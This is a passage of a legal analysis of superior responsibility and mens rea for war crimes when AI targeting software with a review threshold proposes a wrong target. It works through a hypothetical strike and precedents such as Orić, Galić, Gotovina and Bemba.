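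The proposal stretches criminal law beyond its text when applied to developers and procurement officers. Under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, judges must construe the definition of a crime strictly and may not extend it by analogy. Scharf and Bazzy could answer that Article 28 defines who is liable for a crime, not the crime itself. They could also cite the Čelebići appeal, where the judges accepted that the ban on retroactive punishment leaves courts free to interpret and clarify the elements of crimes. But courts have used that freedom to work out what control over people means, and here there are no subordinates to control. In the same judgment, the appeal judges quoted the trial judges' remark that the law "does not know of a universal superior without a corresponding subordinate". Legislators could create a new offence for developers, but if judges created it, the first defendants would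 have had no fair warning.

Civilians in industry have no general exemption from superior responsibility. After the Second World War, a tribunal in the French occupation zone of Germany convicted managers of the Roechling steelworks over the ill-treatment of forced labourers. The ICTY read that case as one of superior responsibility based on the industrialists' actual powers of control. A manager at a software company could likewise be the superior of its engineers and answer for their crimes, but would have no command over the soldiers who use the product.

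### The human subordinates in the worked example

A prosecutor can leave the dispute about machines alone, because the commander has three human subordinates.

The strike officer is the obvious subordinate, because the commander can forbid that officer to act on unreviewed outputs, require a fresh check of every identity, or remove the officer and refer the case for prosecution. The trial judges at the International Criminal Court held that intermediate ranks do not matter as long as the commander has effective control, and that there is no minimum number of subordinates. They also held that prosecutors may identify perpetrators by their unit, so if investigators never learned who ordered this strike, they could name the strike cell instead.

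The configuring officer attacked nobody, but a commander can be liable even if the subordinate did not carry out the crime in person. The Bemba judges noted that the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals can also hold commanders responsible for subordinates who plan, instigate, or aid and abet crimes. If the configuring officer knowingly helped an unlawful attack by choosing the threshold value, the commander could in principle be liable for failing to prevent the officer from doing so.

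The reviewer cannot be held responsible in this case, having never seen the proposal. This changes for errors that a reviewer sees and approves, and there were eight of these in the illustrative week.

All of these routes require that a subordinate committed a crime, and an honest mistake about who the man was may not be one. If there was a crime, the prosecutor can establish command over the person who committed it and treat the software as a tool.

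An order from the commander to hold all unreviewed proposals until someone had checked them would have stopped this strike. The defence might say that nobody can control 800 unreviewed outputs a week. That is a fair point about any single target, and the IRMCT entry mentions factors that might impede a superior's ability to prevent and punish, but the commander doesn't need to look at each target to give such an order. Bemba's trial judges took a similarly broad view of control. They relied on his power to send the contingent abroad or withdraw it and on his regular contact with its senior officers, and they said that direct operational orders were not decisive.

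### Control over the setting and control over people

In an ordinary unit, the person who decides how the work gets done usually commands the people doing it, but with a review threshold, different people may hold these two roles.

| Person | Can change the threshold? | Can prevent or punish crimes by others? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Perhaps, through a default or an update | Only by employees, if there are any |
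| Configuring officer | Yes | No, unless this officer leads a team |
| Commander | Yes, by order | Yes |
| Reviewer | No | No |
| Strike officer | No | Perhaps, by the crew that carries out the strike |

The International Criminal Court requires a commander to be senior to the perpetrators in some formal or informal hierarchy. The configuring officer has no such position over the strike officer, who is free to ignore anything the configuring officer says. By entering a threshold of zero, the configuring officer could have sent practically every proposal to a reviewer, who might have saved the family. That is a material ability to prevent the crime only in a loose sense, since a technician who could unplug the radios has the same ability.

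Control over the threshold does matter once someone is a superior, because it adds to what that person could have done. The commander in the example could have stopped the strike by giving the strike cell an order or by having the threshold changed.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the vendor has locked the value at 0.6 and the contract forbids changes. The commander no longer controls the setting but still commands the people, and can order the strike cell to verify every identity or to stop using the software. The vendor has not gained command over anyone. Buchan and Tsagourias allow one exception, which they think would be very rare. If a programmer outside the chain of command fixes how a weapon will behave, and the commander decides when to use it and relies on the programming without question, both might have effective control. This exception works only if the weapon is a subordinate,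 so on Spadaro's view the programmer would command nobody. But if a company engineer sat in the headquarters and gave the staff instructions they had to obey, the engineer could, like Mucić, be a superior without any appointment.

A new commander may also inherit the value. If the predecessor left on Monday and the strike took place on Tuesday, the new commander controlled the strike cell, and it doesn't matter who chose 0.6. If the strike took place on Sunday, the new commander is probably not liable for failing to punish it. Buchan and Tsagourias report that courts from Nuremberg onwards have required the superior to have had control when the subordinates committed the crimes. They disagree with those courts and argue that a successor who learns of past crimes by an autonomous weapon should have to reassess, reprogram or decommission it, or ask others to. On either view, a new commander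 who keeps using the value can't rely on the fact that a predecessor chose it as a defence when a later strike goes wrong.

In a coalition, it may be unclear whose subordinates the staff are. If a partner's software sorts the proposals and the commander's own strike cell acts on them, the commander cannot shed responsibility for the cell by pointing to the foreign software. Bemba's lawyers made a comparable argument, that his soldiers had come under the authority of the Central African Republic, but the trial judges found that the contingent had cooperated with the local authorities while command stayed with Bemba's movement. They added that control need not be exclusive and that several superiors can be responsible for the same troops at once. But if the partner also supplies the reviewers, and only their own officers can give them orders or discipline them, those reviewers are not the commander's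 subordinates. The Bemba judges held that merely taking part in a joint operation does not give a commander control over every unit in it. The commander could report a reviewer's misconduct to the partner, but so could anyone else in the headquarters, and being able to report it does not make the commander the reviewer's superior.

The remaining case is the staff officer who can change the value but commands nobody, like the configuring officer in the worked example. Courts after the Second World War disagreed about chiefs of staff, who hold a more senior version of this position. The Tokyo tribunal convicted Akira Muto, chief of staff to the Japanese commander in the Philippines, after finding that he had been in a position "to influence policy". An American tribunal at Nuremberg held that a chief of staff has no command authority over subordinate units, can only bring crimes to the commander's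 attention, and is guilty only if he takes part in criminal orders or in carrying them out. The ICTY reviewed both rulings, found no consistent precedent in them and kept effective control as the test. Under that test, the configuring officer would be a superior only of people who report to that officer, such as a clerk who enters the values. The configuring officer may know more than anyone else in the building about what the threshold lets through, but a prosecutor would have to prove the officer's own part in the crime.

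## Whether the error is a crime at all

The commander in the worked example had control over the strike officer. But Spadaro calls a superior's liability derivative, so if the strike officer committed no crime, the commander is not liable under this doctrine, however carelessly the headquarters was run. The strike officer believed the man was a fighter. Killing an enemy fighter is generally lawful in war, and people who honestly think they are doing that usually lack the mental element of a war crime.

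The underlying crime is therefore the hardest element for a prosecutor to do without. A prosecutor who cannot show command over software can rely on command over people, and one who cannot prove that a commander knew of a crime can argue that the commander should have known. But if the subordinate committed no crime, the prosecutor has no similar alternative. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) gives the examples that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody is criminally liable. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) extends the problem to a human who relies on an algorithm, as the strike officer does.

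### The Orić appeal

Naser Orić commanded Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica, where guards and outsiders abused Serb detainees in 1992 and 1993 and beat some to death. Trial judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) sentenced him to two years in prison for failing to prevent murder and cruel treatment. The appeal judges reversed the conviction in *Prosecutor v. Naser Orić* (2008).

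The trial judges had not found that any of the killers were Orić's subordinates. The only culpable subordinate they had identified was Atif Krdžić, commander of the military police, who held the prisoners. They wrote that his "conspicuous absence" from the detention sites coincided with more killings, and that he was responsible for what the guards did, but they never said which form of criminal participation made him guilty. The appeal judges reasoned that Krdžić had not committed the crimes himself and could hardly have encouraged them by standing by, since he wasn't there. He could have aided them by omission only if his absence had a substantial effect on them and he knew it was helping, and the trial judges had made no finding on either point. The trial judges had also considered only whether Orić knew about the crimes, when they should have considered whether he knew, or had reason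 to know, about Krdžić's own criminal conduct.

According to the ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary For Naser Orić* (2008), the appeal judges had no doubt that grave crimes had taken place, but proof of the crimes alone could not sustain a conviction. When asked, the prosecutors could not point to evidence that would supply what was missing.

The judges ruled that findings were missing, not that Krdžić was innocent, but their ruling still sets a demanding standard for the worked example. Somebody had plainly murdered the detainees in Srebrenica, and the court failed only to connect a guilty subordinate to the accused, whereas it is doubtful that the worked example has a guilty subordinate at all. Like Krdžić and unlike the guards, the configuring officer was elsewhere when the harm was done. A prosecutor would need to identify a subordinate, at least by unit, and prove what crime that person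 committed or helped to commit, including its mental element.

### Intent, recklessness and the two bodies of law

Criminal lawyers rank mental states by how close they come to wanting the result. Purpose is at the top, followed by knowledge that the result is practically certain. Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and taking it without justification. Civil-law countries have a similar category called dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees a result as possible and accepts it. Negligence is the failure to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

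Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary, which *War Torts* quotes, interprets that word to include recklessness, the attitude of someone who, without being certain of a result, "accepts the possibility of it happening". In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this reading at the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. The trial judges held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, but that negligence is not enough. The appeal judges accepted that definition in 2006 and raised Galić's sentence from 20 years to life.

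The Rome Statute is worded differently. Article 8 covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, Article 30 is satisfied if the person knows it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Spadaro notes that the court's appeal judges have interpreted this as virtual certainty. According to a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, in addition to the Article 30 requirements, the perpetrator of this crime must intend civilians to be the object of the attack, which "first and foremost" means having that as a purpose.

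Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, argues for reading recklessness and dolus eventualis into the Rome Statute's crime. She reasons that a person who launches an AI-supported attack, knowing and accepting that it may well hit civilians, acts criminally, but that a requirement of purpose does not cover this conduct. The obstacle is the Statute's text, because "intentionally" is narrower than "wilfully" and Article 22 resolves any ambiguity in favour of the accused.

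Galić's weight as a precedent is also in dispute. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) tests the assertion that recklessness is sufficient by following it through Galić and two later cases at the same tribunal. Galić's troops sniped at and shelled civilians for nearly two years in a campaign that the judges found was meant to spread terror, which is very different from dropping one bomb on the wrong house. Calling the strike "indiscriminate" wouldn't settle the matter either. Wilt (2021) points out that this label covers everything from a malicious wish to kill civilians, through callous disregard for their lives, to an attack on a military target that the attacker knows will cause excessive civilian harm.

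### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable. An officer who sincerely believes, on foolish grounds, that a civilian is a fighter does not intend to attack a civilian. The grounds still matter as evidence, because the weaker they are, the harder it is to persuade a court that the officer held the belief.

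The Galić trial judges were less forgiving. They presumed that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. Prosecutors then had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant, and that the attacker was aware, or should have been aware, that the victim was a civilian. "Should have been aware" sounds like negligence, which the same judges had just excluded, so the two statements are hard to reconcile. American military law takes a middle position. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, an honest mistake is a defense if the crime requires specific intent or actual knowledge, but the mistake must also be reasonable if the crime requires only general intent.

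Reasonableness has an older role in deciding whether an attack was lawful. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, trace it to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 as they retreated. He expected Soviet forces to pursue them, but the pursuit never came in force. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged his decision by the situation as it had appeared to him. Under this test, a commander's decision is judged by what the commander could reasonably conclude from the information available, without hindsight. A strike can fail this test and still not be a war crime under the Rome Statute.

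The table shows how these rules would apply to different versions of the strike officer.

| What the strike officer thought | Under the Galić approach | Under the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| He is a civilian and I want to kill him | Guilty | Guilty |
| He is almost certainly a civilian | Guilty | Probably guilty |
| He may well be a civilian, but I will strike anyway | Guilty | Disputed |
| He is a fighter (a careful officer would have doubted it) | Unclear | Not guilty |
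| He is a fighter (a careful officer would have agreed) | Not guilty | Not guilty |

### The people in the worked example

The strike officer belongs in one of the last two rows. In a headquarters that employs reviewers, it is natural to assume that someone has already confirmed the man's identity. The assumption may still have been careless, since one question would have shown it was wrong. Either way, the officer did not foresee that the man might be a civilian, so even a court that accepted recklessness as sufficient would probably acquit. Bo's 2021 article reaches a similar conclusion about most cases in which people and machines select targets together. The machine changes what its users perceive, and they can't consciously accept a risk they don't perceive.

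Suppose instead that the officer knew the proposal was an unreviewed output and knew the figures from the illustrative week, when one in 80 unreviewed outputs was wrong. A court would have to consider whether the risk was justified, which depends on how urgent the strike was and how easily the officer could have checked. If a one-in-80 chance of error always made a strike reckless, striking on an output that a reviewer had approved would be worse, because nearly one in 20 of those was wrong, and few strikes in any war would pass such a test.

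The analysis of the strike officer also applies to the reviewers who approved the eight wrong outputs that week. A reviewer who missed the error made a mistake, but one who noticed signs of a civilian and clicked "approve" to clear the queue may have been reckless.

The obvious charge against the configuring officer is aiding and abetting, but that requires a crime to assist. If the strike officer is innocent, the charge generally fails. The same applies to the developer, whose work is further removed. Spadaro adds that a prosecutor would have to connect the developer's conduct to the armed conflict and show that it caused the crime. Either the configuring officer or the developer could still be guilty independently, but only if they had the required mental element themselves. If the configuring officer were guilty on that basis, the commander would again have a guilty subordinate, even though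 the strike officer was innocent.

The bomb also killed the man's family, and the mistake was only about him. If the strike officer knew they were at home, the officer knew that civilians would die. The law treats such deaths as incidental to an attack on a military target. The Rome Statute makes them a war crime if the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, but only in international conflicts. Because the officer believed the man was a fighter, the harm is weighed against the advantage of killing a fighter. If the proposal described a low-ranking fighter in a house full of children, a prosecutor might have a case that doesn't depend on the software's error.

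### What a warning would change

Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a weapon that is programmed to attack a tank but instead goes after a bus full of civilians, while its operator fails to stop it. The post considers both an operator who missed the risk and one who foresaw it and carried on. Under the Galić approach this difference can decide the case, because the operator who foresaw the risk is reckless, while the one who missed it is at most negligent. Under the Rome Statute both may escape criminal responsibility, unless the one who foresaw the risk was practically certain of what would happen.

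The strike officer's legal position would likewise depend on the information on the screen. If a label stated that no person had checked the proposal, the officer could not claim to have assumed that somebody had. But the label would not suggest that the target was a civilian. A message from an analyst who recognised the house as a schoolteacher's would suggest that, and an officer who read it and struck anyway would be at least reckless. It is harder to say how the law would treat an officer who left the message unopened for fear of what it contained. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as evidence of knowledge, but they first have to find that it was deliberate.

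Spadaro argues that the first malfunction that leads to a violation may not be a crime by the operator, in which case the superior is not liable either. After that, both are on notice that the system can fail. If the operator uses it again with the required mental state and commits a war crime, the superior can be liable for failing to prevent the crime. Trabucco and Larsen hold that a responsible commander must stop using a decision-support system as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability.

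This reasoning works well for a weapon that visibly hits the wrong thing, but badly for a review threshold, because the first error may never come to light. Knowing about an earlier error also does not by itself establish intent, since an officer who knows the system was wrong about one man may later sincerely believe it is right about another.

### The 200-metre standard in Gotovina

Prosecutors rarely have a confession, so courts infer what people intended from what they did. The Yugoslavia tribunal tried to do this with a fixed distance at the trial of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose artillery shelled Knin and other Serb-held towns in August 1995. The trial judges reasoned in 2011 that a shell aimed at a military target should land within 200 metres of it. They treated shells that fell further from any target they could identify as evidence that the gunners had aimed at civilian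 areas. That inference was central to Gotovina's conviction, and he was sentenced to 24 years in prison.

On appeal in 2012, all five judges agreed that the trial judges had erred in deriving the 200-metre standard, because they had not explained where it came from and no evidence in the record supported it. The trial judges had also applied it to every town, although the guns fired from different distances and wind and air temperature affect where a shell lands. The appeal judges then acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two. The two dissenters thought the other evidence deserved more weight than the majority gave it.

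A prosecutor might argue in the same way from an error rate, that a headquarters that passes ten wrong targets a week without a check must be indifferent to whom it kills. After Gotovina, that argument would need evidence of how often such a system goes wrong in comparable conditions when people use it carefully. The defence faces the same difficulty wherever the law requires a mistake to be reasonable. If a strike officer cites a low risk score as grounds for trusting a proposal, but nobody has tested the score on similar targets, the score is as unsupported as the 200-metre margin of error in Gotovina.

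### Whether the machine's outward act is enough

Buchan and Tsagourias, who think an autonomous weapon can be a subordinate, answer the problem of the missing crime by building on a distinction that Spadaro attributes to the legal scholar Chantal Meloni. If a subordinate's act was justified, as in self-defence, there was no wrong and the superior is not liable. If the subordinate merely has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, the act remains unlawful, and the superior can still be liable for failing to prevent it or refer it to the authorities. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that the outward act is sufficient, so a commander can be liable when a weapon attacks civilians even if it has no guilty mind. They also argue that a weapon's operational capabilities can amount to a kind of intent and knowledge, a view that Heller (2023) says only a small group of legal scholars share.

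Spadaro replies that an excuse is an exception for someone who could ordinarily be guilty but is not to blame in this instance, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind. In her view, the underlying crime must be complete, including its mental element. The Orić judgment supports her, because the appeal judges required proof beyond reasonable doubt that the subordinate was criminally responsible. That wording is awkward even for Meloni's milder position, since an excused subordinate isn't criminally responsible either.

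The argument has another weakness in the worked example, where a person, not the software, carried out the attack. To use it, a prosecutor would have to say that the strike officer's outward act is enough. But an honest mistake is not an excuse in Meloni's sense, because it removes the mental element itself. If the law no longer required that element, commanders could be convicted over any honest misidentification by their troops that they should have foreseen, with or without AI. Spadaro objects to changing the doctrine along these lines because it would amount to punishing negligence and would widen the existing gap between what superiors did wrong and the crimes courts convict them of.

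### Accidents without culprits

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons may leave some deaths without anyone to convict, but argues that this counts against them only if they leave a larger gap than human soldiers already do. War has always included such deaths. Bo's 2025 reply quotes his examples of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank". Heller cites one estimate that such misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. If machines identify targets better than people do, there should be fewer deaths that nobody answers for.

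This is hard to fault for a single strike, because the strike officer would have had the same defence if a human analyst had mistaken the man for a fighter. But volume complicates the comparison. Trabucco and Larsen report that Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings and other stationary targets, can generate 200 targets in 10 days, which would take 25 to 30 analysts about 200 days. At twenty times the speed, a system that erred a tenth as often as the analysts would still produce wrong targets twice as fast. So whether the gap has grown depends on whether one counts errors per strike or per week. Software also removes a possible culprit, because a human analyst who had doubts and suppressed them may have been reckless, and an investigator can find out whether that happened.

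Bo mainly objects to treating the existing gap as unavoidable. She attributes the gap partly to law written mainly for intended harm, partly to a lack of political will, and partly to the belief that a certain number of mistakes is inevitable. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), which describes how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless. The person estimating casualties feels pressed to give a low figure, the commander relies on that figure and stays within the approved limit, and everyone can blame the intelligence. Bo asks whether the word "mistake" is too often used to conceal systemic failures and avoid accountability.

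The worked example fits this description closely. The strike officer was mistaken about who the man was, but headquarters knowingly chose to let 800 outputs a week go forward without a check. Calling the whole event a mistake describes the officer's error and leaves out that decision. Still, Orić requires a particular subordinate who committed a crime, and a systemic failure doesn't give a prosecutor one.

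Bo expects the law to move towards punishing failures of supervision, and towards mental elements based on knowledge and risk, so that cases would depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. This would change little for a strike officer who suspected nothing, but it would matter more for the configuring officer, who set the threshold at 0.6 knowing that no reviewer would see anything scoring below it.

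## Knowledge: what a known error rate tells a commander

The commander who approved the threshold knew as well as the configuring officer what it would keep from reviewers, but had never heard of the man or his family. To convict the commander, a prosecutor must prove actual or constructive knowledge of a subordinate's crime, and if the strike officer made an honest mistake, there may have been no crime to know about. Suppose instead that the strike officer did commit a crime, by bombing the house after an analyst warned that it belonged to a schoolteacher. The commander heard about the warning only afterwards. Before the strike, the only relevant thing the commander knew was that about one in 80 unreviewed outputs was wrong.

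### The tests from Yamashita to Bemba

Japanese troops in the Philippines murdered and raped civilians on a huge scale between October 1944 and September 1945, while Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded them. He said he had neither ordered the crimes nor known about them. An American military commission sentenced him to death, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to stop the execution. The commission said a commander could be criminally liable if such crimes were widespread and he made no effective attempt to "discover and control" them, though it thought it "absurd" to consider him a murderer because one of his soldiers had committed a murder. Critics have read this as liability without fault. In the Čelebići appeal, the ICTY instead reasoned that so many crimes over so many months had put Yamashita on notice, so he should have investigated.

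In March 2000, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal adopted an openly negligence-based test in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat officer whose troops had massacred Muslim villagers. They held that a commander's ignorance excused him if he had been diligent, but not if it came from neglecting his duties. Prosecutors in the Čelebići appeal argued for much the same rule, but the appeal judges rejected it in 2001. They held that neglecting to acquire knowledge is not an offence under the tribunal's statute, and that a superior is liable only if available information would have put him on notice of his subordinates' crimes. The judges in Blaškić's own appeal followed Čelebići in 2004 and corrected the trial judgment.

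The Čelebići judges said that general information, in any form, is enough to put a superior on notice, and that it need not describe particular crimes. They gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard* (2008), a page in the tribunals' case-law database, shows how later judges refined this. In 2002, in the case of a mayor named Ignace Bagilishema, the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges held that notice requires information that the superior's own subordinates might commit crimes, not just information about the general situation. They also advised trial judges to stop describing superior responsibility in terms of negligence.

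Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison in Foča, in eastern Bosnia, where guards beat and tortured detainees. Torture requires a prohibited purpose, such as extracting a confession, and an arbitrary beating lacks one. The appeal judges held in 2003 that information about beatings alone did not make Krnojelac liable for torture. Liability also required information, however general, that alerted him to the risk of beatings for such a purpose, and the judges found that he had it.

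Two appeals in 2008 dealt with whether past crimes warn a commander of future ones. Enver Hadžihasanović commanded a corps of the Bosnian army, some of whose soldiers abused prisoners. The judges held that a superior who knows of past crimes and fails to punish them does not automatically know that the same group will commit more. But the past crimes may be alarming enough to require an inquiry, depending on the circumstances. Failing to punish them adds to the risk, because soldiers are likely to take the failure as acceptance.

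Pavle Strugar was a Yugoslav general whose forces had already shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik when they attacked the nearby hill of Srđ in December 1991. The trial judges found that, before the attack, he had notice of "a real and obvious prospect" that his troops would shell the town again. They thought this was not enough, because the law required something like a substantial likelihood. The appeal judges held that this was an error, and that information is sufficient if it is alarming enough to put the superior on notice of a risk of crimes and to justify further inquiry, even if the risk is not strong.

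The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies a different text, which makes a military commander liable if he "should have known". When pre-trial judges sent Jean-Pierre Bemba to trial, they described this standard as "a form of negligence" (ICC, 2009). They said that commanders must actively find out what their troops are doing, whether or not information about crimes is available at the time. For a definition, the judges quoted the Blaškić trial judgment without noting that the appeal judges had rejected it. A commentary in International Justice Monitor called this a serious methodological error. The criticism is fair, but the judges' conclusion can still stand because they also relied on the drafting history, which shows that states wanted a stricter rule for military commanders than for other superiors.

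The later Bemba rulings did not settle the matter. The prosecution argued that Bemba actually knew of the crimes. In its trial judgment, the ICC (2016) considered switching to "should have known" but decided against it, so the conviction is no authority for the negligence reading. *New court same division* points out that the appeal majority that acquitted him in 2018 dealt mainly with the measures he had taken, not with the other disputed elements.

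### Which test applies where

The "had reason to know" test, as Čelebići defines it, binds trial judges at the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals and their successor, but those courts deal only with their own wars. A case about AI targeting would go to a national court, which applies its own law, or to the ICC, which applies Article 28 and can treat the tribunals' rulings as guidance. ICC pre-trial judges did so in the 2009 decision, where they said that the signs those tribunals look for may also help show what a commander should have known. But no ICC appeal ruling confirms the negligence reading, and a pre-trial decision does not bind later judges.

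The tests are closer than their wording suggests. The Čelebići judges wrote that if "had reason to know" includes a duty to inquire further whenever general information calls for it, it does not differ materially from the "should have known" standard in some of the cases after the Second World War. The tests differ when a commander had no information because nobody collected any. That is unusual with human troops, because their drinking, their bragging and witnesses to their acts can alert a commander, but it can easily happen when nobody reviews an AI's outputs.

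### Near-certainty about errors

If 1.25% of the 800 unreviewed outputs are wrong and the errors are independent of each other, the chance that at least one gets through in a week is

1 − 0.9875^800 ≈ 0.99996,

or about 99.996%. A week without an error would come along roughly once in 450 years. Independence matters here. If every error came from a faulty data feed that was active one week in four, there would be 40 errors in that week and none in the other three. The average would still be ten a week, but the chance of an error in any given week would be only 25%.

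A prosecutor could argue that a 99.996% probability is knowledge by any standard. Virtual certainty about a consequence satisfies Article 30 of the Rome Statute. The ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), the same pre-trial ruling in the Bemba case, explains that this means the consequence will follow unless something unforeseen prevents it. A commander who approves the threshold on Monday can be virtually certain that wrong targets will reach the strike cell by Sunday. Not knowing which targets will be wrong is a poor excuse, because someone who poisons ten of the 800 bottles in a shop doesn't know who will drink from them, and no court would acquit on that ground.

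The defence would reply that the commander was 98.75% sure that any particular unreviewed output was correct, leaving a 1.25% chance of error. Both this figure and the 99.996% describe the same week, but the 99.996% applies if the relevant act is approving the threshold, and the 1.25% applies if it is a single strike. The poisoner's relevant act is plainly the poisoning, but command responsibility concerns subordinates' crimes, and the strike officer commits each crime in a separate strike.

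Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison, two judges who voted to acquit Bemba, support the defence on this point. In their separate opinion to the ICC (2018) appeal judgment, they argue that a court must identify each criminal act and link the accused to it. In their view, general information about "generic criminal conduct" is not knowledge of any actual crime. A commander knows that troops are about to commit a crime only if he or she has fairly specific information, unless particular subordinates have an established pattern of criminal behaviour. An error rate identifies the strike cell, the kind of proposal and the week, but it does not identify a crime.

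Another reason to distrust the 99.996% is that it depends heavily on volume. If the system made a tenth as many errors, with 0.125% of unreviewed outputs wrong, the chance of at least one error would still be 63% in a week and 98% in four weeks. Any commander who runs a large enough operation for long enough will become virtually certain of an error, even after doing everything possible to prevent it. Treating that certainty as knowledge of a crime would make guilt depend on the size of the operation.

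The error rate is weak evidence of actual knowledge but much stronger evidence of notice. After Strugar, a prosecutor doesn't have to show that crimes were likely, only that the commander had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Ten wrong targets a week would justify an inquiry, but they give the commander notice of errors, and the doctrine requires notice of crimes.

### Bombs that miss

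Every munition has a failure rate, and commanders know it. If one guided bomb in a hundred misses because its guidance fails, a commander who orders 500 dropped can be more than 99% sure that at least one will miss. Some of the bombs that miss may hit homes. Nobody concludes that this commander knowingly killed civilians, and it isn't obvious why an error rate in targeting software should be treated more harshly. Similarly, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison write that a generic risk that troops may commit crimes is "inherent in every military operation" and obliges a commander only to take general measures such as discipline, training and proper rules of engagement.

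One reply is that a bomb misses after somebody has chosen a lawful target, whereas a wrong output is a mistake in choosing the target and sends a working bomb to a civilian's house. International humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and a headquarters that lets 800 proposals a week through without a check is cutting back on verification. A proposal is also easier to check, since a reviewer could have looked at the family's address in ten minutes, while nobody can inspect a guidance unit after the bomb has left the aircraft.

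These differences are real but not absolute. Armed forces can inspect bombs in storage or buy better ones. A failure rate can also put a commander on notice by itself, for instance if a third of the bombs from one batch go astray and the commander keeps using that batch next to a hospital. The objection shows only that knowing a failure rate is not the same as knowing of a crime.

In a post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, law professor Chris Jenks compares human and machine error. In his example, a crewed weapon system and an AI-enabled one each mistake a school for an enemy command post and attack it. The commander knows about both mistakes and sends both systems out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings. For Jenks, the commander's criminal liability depends on what was reasonably foreseeable, whichever system is involved. On that approach, the question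 in both cases is whether the commander had learned enough about the failures to expect the next one.

### Errors are not crimes

Krnojelac is the most difficult precedent for a prosecutor who relies on an error rate. Beatings and torture can involve the same act, but the judges required separate notice of torture's prohibited purpose. A mistaken killing and a criminal one can also involve the same act, and the difference is the strike officer's state of mind. An error rate gives the commander notice of mistaken killings, but not of that state of mind. A footnote in a later Rwanda appeal, also on the IRMCT page, states the general rule that a commander must have reason to know the facts that make the conduct criminal.

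The prosecutor's best answer is the drunken soldiers in Čelebići. Drinking before a mission is not a war crime, but the judges accepted it as notice because it makes crimes more likely. A known error rate could give notice in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because drink weakens a soldier's restraint, while a software error can lead a well-meaning soldier to kill the wrong person without making anyone guiltier. But wrong proposals do give careless or callous officers more opportunities. Suppose one in a hundred wrong outputs comes with a visible sign that the target is a civilian, and the strike officer ignores it. The chance of at least one such strike is about 10% in any week, but more than 99% over a year.

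The commander's notice of those strikes depends on what he or she has heard about the people in the strike cell. Complaints from analysts that nobody reads their warnings would be notice, as would a record showing that officers routinely dismiss alerts about children in a building. The usual test, which the Case Matrix Network reproduces from the case of the Rwandan army chief Augustin Bizimungu, refers to a risk of "similar crimes". In the worked example, a similar crime would be another strike by an officer who ignored a sign of civilians. The error rate becomes important when combined with evidence like this, because the commander can use it to judge how often the officers' carelessness will matter.

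A commander can have notice of possible crimes even if the headquarters calls these events something else. The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges rejected a comparable defence from Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of a radio station that incited genocide. They held that he had reason to know of a significant risk of incitement, so it was irrelevant that nobody had denounced the broadcasts as crimes at the time. If a weekly summary lists "misidentifications" and the entries describe officers bombing houses after a warning, the commander has notice of possible crimes.

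In the original example, the strike officer suspected nothing, so there was no crime for the commander to know about. The "should have known" standard doesn't change this, because under Article 28 it applies to crimes that the forces were committing or about to commit. It doesn't cover a commander's negligent failure to discover honest mistakes.

### The threshold also filters what the commander learns

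Unlike a commander's orders in an ordinary unit, an order setting a review threshold partly determines whether news of a crime exists. In the illustrative week, reviewers reject 32 of the 200 outputs they see, and someone can report that number. The other 800 outputs produce no rejections because nobody reviews them. If the commander loosens the threshold so that reviewers see only 100 outputs, the number of rejections will probably fall, and the weekly report may make the software appear to have improved. If reviewers see no outputs, the report will list no errors.

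Under Čelebići, a commander can be on notice only if the information already exists. A commander who abolishes review may therefore be harder to convict than one who has a fifth of the outputs reviewed and so collects evidence of error every week. Under the ICC's pre-trial ruling, belonging to an organised structure with established reporting and monitoring systems can also help to prove actual knowledge, so good reporting gives prosecutors more evidence against the commander. Only a duty to seek information removes the advantage of having no reports.

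The commander in the worked example can't claim total ignorance, however. A 16% rejection rate among the riskiest proposals is general information that the software makes mistakes, and it gives the commander an obvious reason to ask about the 800 proposals that nobody checks. The trial judges in Strugar doubted that further investigation before the attack would have told Strugar anything more, but in this example it would have. Checking a random 80 of the 800 unchecked proposals each week takes about 13 hours, at ten minutes each. If the checkers recognise the errors they see, they have about a 98% chance of finding at least one within four weeks.

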